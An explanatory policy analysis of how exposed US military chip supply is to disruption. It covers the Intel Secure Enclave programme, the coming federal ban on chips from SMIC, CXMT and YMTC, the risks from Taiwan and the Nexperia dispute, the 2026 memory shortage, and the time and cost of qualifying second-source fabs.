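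Secure Enclave is supposed to take that step by paying Intel to set up protected production of leading-edge chips for the military and intelligence agencies. The money comes from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. In 2025 the government turned Intel's grants into a shareholding. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise*, the government invested $8.9 billion in total and Intel received about $5.7 billion of it at once, which leaves about $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave. Intel has put more than 158 million shares in escrow, to be released as the government pays the remainder.

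There are some signs that the security arrangements are being put in place. The Defense Microelectronics Activity has accredited IBM to provide security services for an unnamed "U.S.-based advanced microelectronics manufacturer", which could well be Intel. But weapons that use chips from a Secure Enclave line are probably years away, even if the line is already running, because qualification comes after production starts. The custom parts in fielded weapons still come from GlobalFoundries and the other trusted fabs, at 12 nm and larger.

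Bean, who works on technology policy at the think tank ORF America, expects Secure Enclave to meet only part of the military's need for AI chips, and adds that Intel has troubles. The Pentagon would rely on one company, and the Academies committee warned that "national champions" without competitors have a poor record.

Still, 18A weakens the committee's central claim that the Pentagon could not have both control and the newest node while foreign companies led. An American company now offers a leading-edge process in the United States. If Secure Enclave works, the Pentagon could get most of both in one chip. The main obstacle would then be the cost of designing such a chip for a small order.

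### The ban on certain Chinese chips from December 2027

Congress has also tightened the rules for commercial parts. From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies, the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC (Inside Government Contracts, *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition*, 2026). In February 2026 the FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, published a proposed rule to implement the ban (*Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services*, 2026). It has apparently not yet issued a final version.

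The ban depends on who made the chip and applies at every node. It would cover an American-branded controller made by SMIC, but not a chip from another Chinese fab unless the US government adds that company to the list. For systems that the government designates as critical, the ban also covers equipment that contains no banned chip but uses a product that does. The FAR Council gives the example of a ground control station that controls a drone containing a banned chip.

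Suppliers must make a "reasonable inquiry" and certify the result before they bid. If they later discover or suspect a banned chip, they must report it within 72 hours, although the law would have allowed up to 60 days. The proposal has no exemption for small purchases. Commercial products with no alternative source remain exempt until 23 December 2028.

Equipment the government bought before the deadline can keep its banned chips and receive more of them as spares. This exemption does not seem to cover new copies of an old weapon, so a missile that has been in production for 20 years could need a different memory chip in 2028. *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, warns that some suppliers may have to redesign their products.

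The ban relies on knowledge that many suppliers don't have. A contractor can make a reasonable inquiry, get a wrong answer from a distributor and sign the certificate in good faith. To encourage reporting, the law protects companies from civil liability if they report banned chips in products that someone else made. The Commerce Department may also publish a list of manufacturers that have certified their products as free of banned chips, which other companies could rely on without further checks. That would save each contractor from tracing the same part, but the list would not show where the permitted chips in the Pentagon's weapons come from.

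## Whether older domestic factories would cover a supply disruption

American suppliers got five years' notice of the coming ban on chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, but a blockade or a trade dispute could cut off other parts within days. The United States has many factories for older chips, and weapons need so few of them that a year's supply of one missile part might take up half an hour of a large fab's output. However, a fab can't make a part until engineers have adapted the design to its process, and a weapon programme can't use the new part until it has passed testing. Most American wafers also go abroad for packaging.

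### Losing Taiwan

Taiwan makes older chips as well as new ones, so a weapon that uses only 28 nm or older chips could still depend on the island. Bloomberg Economics estimated, in a study published by Insurance Journal (2026), that losing Taiwan's output would cut the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips by 62 per cent and of less advanced chips by 31 per cent. In its war scenario, China also stops its own exports, which removes another 32 per cent of the world's mature capacity.

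Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to cut production of advanced electronics, such as smartphones, by 60 per cent, and production in industries that use older chips, such as carmaking, by 30 per cent. It expects a war to cut them by 75 and 65 per cent outside China, and to shrink the American economy by 6.6 per cent in the first year. A confidential 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association put the American loss at 11 per cent, according to Taiwan News.

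These estimates cover whole economies, so they are of little use for judging weapons production. Bloomberg Economics assumed that an industry's output falls in proportion to its chip supply, treating every chip as a "golden screw", a part whose absence stops the production line. A government could prevent much of that loss in weapons production by giving weapons makers first claim on the remaining chips, provided those chips work in the weapons.

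Many older domestic factories would not cover a supply disruption. Bean names TSMC and its smaller Taiwanese rival UMC among the main foundries for the F-35 fighter, which uses hundreds of chips. CSIS's *Semiconductors and National Defense* reports that the same two companies make most of the wafers for Xilinx, the American company that invented the FPGA. It adds that nobody knows the full extent of the American military's reliance on Taiwan.

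### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes transistors, diodes and simple logic chips, all far from the leading edge. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government froze the company's assets and management. China's commerce ministry retaliated with export controls on 4 October, according to Caixin Global's *China-Netherlands tussle over Nexperia threatens global auto supply chain* (2025). Transport Topics reported that by the end of October Honda had halved production at its Canadian plant and shut its Mexican one.

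Nexperia had only about 5 per cent of the revenue in the market for automotive silicon discretes, which are single-function parts such as transistors, though its share of the number of parts was much higher (S&P Global, 2025). It had its own wafer fabs in Germany and Britain, but about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). European carmakers were therefore running out of chips that began as European wafers. The Chinese side had a packaging plant but too few wafers, and began looking for other wafer suppliers in the last quarter of 2025.

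Bloomberg Government's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Volkswagen and the car supplier Bosch might need months to switch to other manufacturers, even for such simple parts. China began to exempt shipments for civilian use in November 2025, which eased the shortage for carmakers but would not have helped a missile factory.

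Nexperia survived losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, but Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the company recorded one-off losses equal to more than half its 2025 revenue of $2.04 billion. It has since arranged other packaging capacity and invested more in its own plants.

The same weakness extends to printed circuit boards, which even chips made and packaged in the United States must be mounted on. China makes roughly half of the world's printed circuit boards, according to *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress.

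### Gallium and germanium

China can also restrict the materials that go into chips and sensors. Its 2024 rules generally prohibited exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Beijing suspended that ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). But a separate clause still bans exports to American military users or for military purposes, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

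The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2024) estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cost the US economy 3.4 billion dollars. The abstract of the underlying study, *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, gives 3.1 billion. Either figure is about 0.01 per cent of American GDP. *China's germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion* reports from the same research that gallium prices could rise by more than 150 per cent and germanium prices by 26 per cent.

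A price rise of that size hardly affects the cost of a radar, because a radar uses very little gallium. A layer of gallium nitride 2 micrometres thick on a 6-inch wafer contains about 0.2 grams of gallium. Even if manufacturing wastes nine-tenths of the metal, 100,000 wafers need only about 200 kilograms. Gallium arsenide wafers are made entirely of the compound and contain about 30 grams of gallium each, so 100,000 of them need 3 tonnes, or about half a cubic metre of metal.

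CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* argues that China could use gallium to do significant economic harm to the United States and its allies. But a government could stockpile several years' supply of gallium for military use. Germanium takes more planning because infrared lenses use it in bulk. A lens 5 cm across and 5 mm thick contains about 50 grams, so 100,000 seekers with one such lens each need about 5 tonnes.

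### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory chips became scarce in 2026 without an embargo. AI data centres will take 50 to 70 per cent of this year's memory chip production, according to estimates in CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control 95 per cent of the supply, and all three have shifted production towards high-bandwidth memory. By August, the price of ordinary DRAM had roughly quadrupled since the previous autumn, according to Akhter (2026) in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*.

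In *Financial markets are sounding the alarm on memory chips*, the Washington think tank AEI lists defence contractors among the buyers that AI companies can outbid for memory chips. Contractors also often need older types of memory because they tested their boards with those types years ago. Fleischer (2026), in *How AI Broke the Memory Market*, an article for a circuit-design software company, warns that two of these types, DDR3 and early DDR4, face longer lead times and a rising risk of discontinuation. Relying on older memory doesn't protect contractors from supply problems, since manufacturers can make more money by using their factories for something else.

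Drone programmes also need little memory. A programme that builds 10,000 drones a month with 8 gigabytes each needs 80,000 gigabytes a month. That is about as much memory as in 210 of the processors that Nvidia may sell in 2027, which could have 384 gigabytes each. But a customer that small can't offer Samsung a multi-year contract worth billions.

Military demand is rising. In August the Pentagon gave defence companies three weeks to submit plans to sharply increase weapons production, according to Fortune's *Pentagon tells defense execs to submit plans in 3 weeks* (2026). CGP, an association of government contractors, expects the memory shortage to last until late 2027, when the ban on certain Chinese chips will add to demand for American and allied chips.

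### American factories by node

The United States can make logic chips of nearly every generation. The table lists the main sites and the steps that still usually happen abroad. It includes Micron because no other company listed makes DRAM.

| Company and site | Nodes in late 2026 | Typical products | Main foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments, Texas and Utah | 28 nm and larger, mostly 45–130 nm | Analogue and power chips, microcontrollers | Packaging, mostly in Asia |
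| SkyWater, Minnesota and Texas | 65 nm and larger | Custom and radiation-hardened chips | Some packaging, though it has a line in Florida |
| GlobalFoundries, New York and Vermont | 12 nm and larger | Custom military chips, radio chips, processors | Much of its commercial packaging |
| Samsung, Texas | 14–65 nm in Austin, 2 nm planned in Taylor | Processors and controllers for other companies | Packaging, mostly in Asia |
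| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm, with 3 nm planned | Phone processors, AI accelerators | Advanced packaging in Taiwan, memory from South Korea |
| Intel, Arizona and Oregon | 18A (2 nm class) and older Intel processes | Intel's own processors | Memory, some packaging |
| Micron, Virginia | DRAM | Long-life memory for cars, industry and defence | Packaging, mostly in Asia |

In 2022 CSIS put the American share of outsourced packaging and testing at less than 5 per cent, and new fabs have done little to change that. Wafers from American fabs often return to Taiwan for advanced packaging, according to a summary of press reports in Ground News' *Secret Report Warned Taiwan Chip Loss Would Rival Great Depression*. If Taiwan were blockaded today, TSMC's Arizona fab could keep producing Blackwell wafers, but the plants that normally join them to their memory would be cut off in Taiwan. Intel has advanced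 packaging in New Mexico, but Nvidia would have to adapt its chips to Intel's method and test them again.

Public money has mostly gone to fabs. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) counts 49 projects with awards from the CHIPS Act's main subsidy programme, of which 33 cover chip manufacturing and nine cover packaging and testing. The Commerce Department has paid out 13.1 billion dollars, about 42 per cent of the direct funding. It has cancelled or paused awards under a separate packaging research programme. When the government took its stake in Intel, it dropped the company's remaining construction and production milestones. Each of Intel's six projects now counts as complete once Intel has spent the money, which makes it harder to know when the capacity will exist.

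Memory is the larger gap. Micron makes less than 2 per cent of its memory in the United States, and CSIS expects Micron's new Idaho fabs to open in 2027 at the earliest. Micron has about a quarter of the world DRAM market, so the American share of world production is around half of one per cent. That might be plenty for missiles and drones, if the armed forces could obtain it, but it would be far too little for data centres. High-bandwidth memory comes mainly from South Korea.

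### Redesign, testing and the twelve-month gap

A fab can't simply take over another fab's product, even at the same node. A chip design is a set of shapes drawn for one company's process. Another company's 28 nm transistors switch at slightly different speeds and voltages, and its wires have different minimum spacings. Engineers can usually regenerate the digital parts with software, but they may have to redraw the analogue parts by hand. Many microcontrollers also need on-chip flash memory, which requires manufacturing steps and tools that some fabs don't have.

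After the first wafers are made, manufacturers commonly run sample chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, to find early failures. If the chip passes, the weapon programme has to test it on the circuit board and sometimes in flight. A plausible schedule is 18 months: six for redesign, four for masks and the first wafers, four for testing the chip and four for testing it in the weapon.

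If supply stops and the programme starts looking for a replacement on the same day,

shortfall = monthly use × (months to qualify a second source − months of stock)

If a programme uses 10,000 chips a month, has six months of stock and must wait 18 months for new supply, it will have no chips for the last 12 months. The shortfall is 10,000 × (18 − 6) = 120,000 chips. If each missile needs one of these chips, the factory can't finish 120,000 missiles, even if it has every other part.

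The next table varies the example. It assumes that a fab which has already qualified the part can deliver within four months.

| Situation | Monthly use | Stock lasts | New supply arrives after | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second source | 10,000 | 6 months | 18 months | 120,000 |
| No second source, production doubles | 20,000 | 3 months | 18 months | 300,000 |
| Qualified second source | 10,000 | 6 months | 4 months | None |
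| Qualified second source, production doubles | 20,000 | 3 months | 4 months | 20,000 |

Doubling production makes the shortfall two and a half times as large, because the stock also runs out sooner. This is likely in a war, and the Pentagon's August order is consistent with this.

Building more mature-node fabs would not shorten the 18 months, because the 120,000 chips take only about 30 wafers, or about half an hour of a large fab's output.

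A programme can close the gap in advance by buying more stock or by qualifying a second fab. Another 12 months of stock at 20 dollars a chip costs 2.4 million dollars. A second design for the other fab might cost 20 million dollars, the figure assumed earlier for a simple chip at an older node. The extra stock is therefore cheaper for chips under about 170 dollars, but it could run out during a long crisis, while a second fab can keep delivering.

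The Pentagon would also need to secure production capacity at domestic factories. Odell, DiLorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Risk in Leading-Edge Integrated Circuits*, doubted that it would get access to leading-edge production even if the United States had it, because Apple, Nvidia and other large companies were competing for the same capacity. Under a long-standing priority system based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, American suppliers must fill rated defence orders before ordinary ones. A rated order for 30 wafers at a mature-node factory would disrupt few other customers. But the system can't compel a factory in Taiwan or South Korea, and it can't make a wafer move through several hundred production steps much faster.

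### Guided weapons

Older domestic factories offer the most protection for conventional guidance systems, which use mostly mature parts in small numbers. Many of their analogue and power chips already come from American fabs. If Texas Instruments makes an amplifier in Dallas and packages it in Malaysia, the programme needs only a second packaging plant. Switching to that plant would still require new tests, but far fewer than a new design would.

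FPGAs are harder to replace. Their wafers come largely from Taiwan, and FPGAs from different companies don't share pins, internal circuits or design software. A contractor who switches companies has to rebuild the configuration and usually redesign the board. Intel has made some FPGAs on its own 10 nm process, which gives contractors an alternative to Taiwan for new designs. For a missile already in production, a few years' stock of the existing part is probably better, because the missile will keep using the same part.

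Some weapons contain chips so old that their supply became a problem long ago. Bean writes that many chips in today's weapons are older than those in an 8-bit Nintendo console. The armed forces have already had to replace or stockpile them. In a crisis over Taiwan, a missile with 1980s logic chips might be easier to keep in production than one with a 28 nm FPGA.

### Computers for drones

The American fabs that could make middle-node chips for drones don't make the ones drones currently use. Samsung makes Nvidia's Jetson Orin at 8 nm, and TSMC made the older Jetson TX2 and Skydio's 7 nm Qualcomm processor. The Orin could be moved to 12 nm, but the chip would be very large and use more power. Nvidia's 12 nm V100 fits 21 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, so the Orin's 17 billion would need about 660 square millimetres, close to the largest chip a factory can print.

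A smaller design would make more sense, since a small object detector uses very little of an Orin's speed. GlobalFoundries in New York could make it at 12 nm, and Samsung in Austin could make it at 14 nm. GlobalFoundries licensed its 14 nm process from Samsung in 2014, so moving a design between those two should take less work than moving one from TSMC. Developers would also have to convert their neural networks to run on the new chip, which typically takes weeks or months and can be done while the chip is still being tested.

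Designing a new processor for domestic production could easily cost 100 million dollars. For a programme that builds 10,000 drones a month, a year's extra stock of Orin modules would cost 60 million, at 500 dollars each. The modules also include memory, which a new processor would still need from Micron or a Korean supplier. But drone designs change so quickly that an armed force could be left with a large stock of unwanted modules. The strongest case for a government to pay for a domestic chip before a crisis is that many small programmes could share it, which would spread the design cost.

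### Data centres

Existing accelerators would keep working if the supply of new ones stopped. Even if every unexpected interruption in Meta's Llama 3 training run had destroyed a chip, the annual loss would have been 17 per cent, and at that rate more than two-thirds of the chips would still work after two years. The true loss was far lower, because many interruptions were not caused by chip failures and technicians could restart or repair the machines.

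In an emergency, the Pentagon could also take computing time from commercial customers. GenAI.mil's early load would have filled only a tiny part of one large commercial data centre, so the Pentagon could take a small share of such sites and leave commercial customers with less capacity. Getting security approval for classified work might delay this.

The United States would lose the ability to expand its stock of AI accelerators or replace old ones. It could still repeat today's largest training runs, but it could not build the much larger clusters that developers expect to use next. This would matter most against a rival that keeps adding chips. Huawei's output is still so far below Nvidia's that the United States would probably remain well ahead after a year without new accelerators, but it might not after several years.

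Older American fabs could do little to make up for the lost supply. If GlobalFoundries made a training chip like the 12 nm V100 and got about 30 working chips per wafer, 230,000 chips would take fewer than 8,000 wafers, which a large fab processes in about six days. Those chips together would have about 4 per cent of the computing power of Amazon's data centre for Anthropic. They would also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which would already be delaying the newer chips from Arizona.

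### Fabs, allies and stockpiles compared

| Hedge | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fabs at home | New accelerators, later drone computers | Needs packaging and memory that are mostly in Asia |
| Subsidised mature fabs | Cars, industry and other large civilian users | Weapons need little capacity, and each part still needs qualification |
| Allied sourcing | Memory, ordinary packaging, existing designs | Asian allies could be in the same war |
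| Stockpiles | Guidance chips, gallium, spare accelerators | Runs out, and fast-changing products go out of date |

The case for leading-edge fabs depends on large models. Bean argues that TSMC's Arizona plants reduce dependence on Taiwan, especially if advanced packaging follows. Until that packaging exists, spending on it would probably protect supply more than spending the same amount on another fab. American-made chips also cost over 25 per cent more, according to Ground News, so commercial customers may not order enough to keep the fabs full without further subsidies or tariffs.

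The main reason to build new mature-node fabs at home is civilian demand. If a war cut off chips from both Taiwan and China, carmakers and power companies would need millions of wafers, and new domestic fabs would help supply them. The armed forces would benefit indirectly, because fabs with steady commercial orders keep older processes in production. But if the goal is to protect the supply of chips for missiles, qualifying parts at existing fabs is faster and far cheaper than building new ones.

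Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues for working with allies because the United States could not secure its AI supply chain without Taiwan's cooperation. That is true of today's supply chain and is a reason to prevent the loss of Taiwan, but it is not a plan for coping with that loss. South Korea and Japan would be only a partial substitute. The Bloomberg Economics study in Insurance Journal assumed that a war would disrupt Japanese and Korean ports, and estimated South Korea's loss at 23 per cent of GDP. European and American factories are safer from that disruption, but they make hardly any memory chips.

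The dispute over Chinese memory shows how civilian and military interests can diverge. Apple wants to buy DRAM from CXMT for devices it sells in China. Akhter, a lawyer at Microsoft writing in a personal capacity, objects that this would help a state-backed company become a global competitor. He wants the government to put CXMT on the Entity List and expand allied production. Microsoft would gain from larger allied supplies, as he acknowledges, although shutting out a cheap supplier would hurt it in the short run. The decision matters less for weapons than either side might suggest, because they need so little memory that a long-term contract with Micron's Virginia plant would protect their supply more directly than any change in what Apple buys.

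Stockpiles and qualified second sources look like the best value for guidance chips. Neither requires a new fab, and the Pentagon can start with the parts whose shortage would hold up the most weapons. Those parts are hard to identify, though, because the Pentagon often can't tell where its suppliers' chips come from.

### Europe

European factories would cover a disruption about as well as American ones for guidance chips, but less well for everything else. Infineon, STMicroelectronics and NXP make microcontrollers, power chips and radio chips in European fabs. GlobalFoundries makes 22 nm chips in Dresden, and a joint venture led by TSMC plans to add 28 to 12 nm production there from 2027. The new plant could supply drone computers if someone designs a suitable chip for it. Intel makes 4 nm-class processors in Ireland, but these are its own products, and no European company offers a data-centre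 accelerator comparable to Nvidia's.

Europe also has no large DRAM manufacturer, and Nexperia's customers learned that much of its packaging was done in China. The most useful step for a European missile maker is therefore to qualify a packaging plant outside China for the chips that European fabs already produce. Europe could keep running its existing accelerators, but it has fewer than the United States, and replacements would depend on the United States as well as Taiwan.
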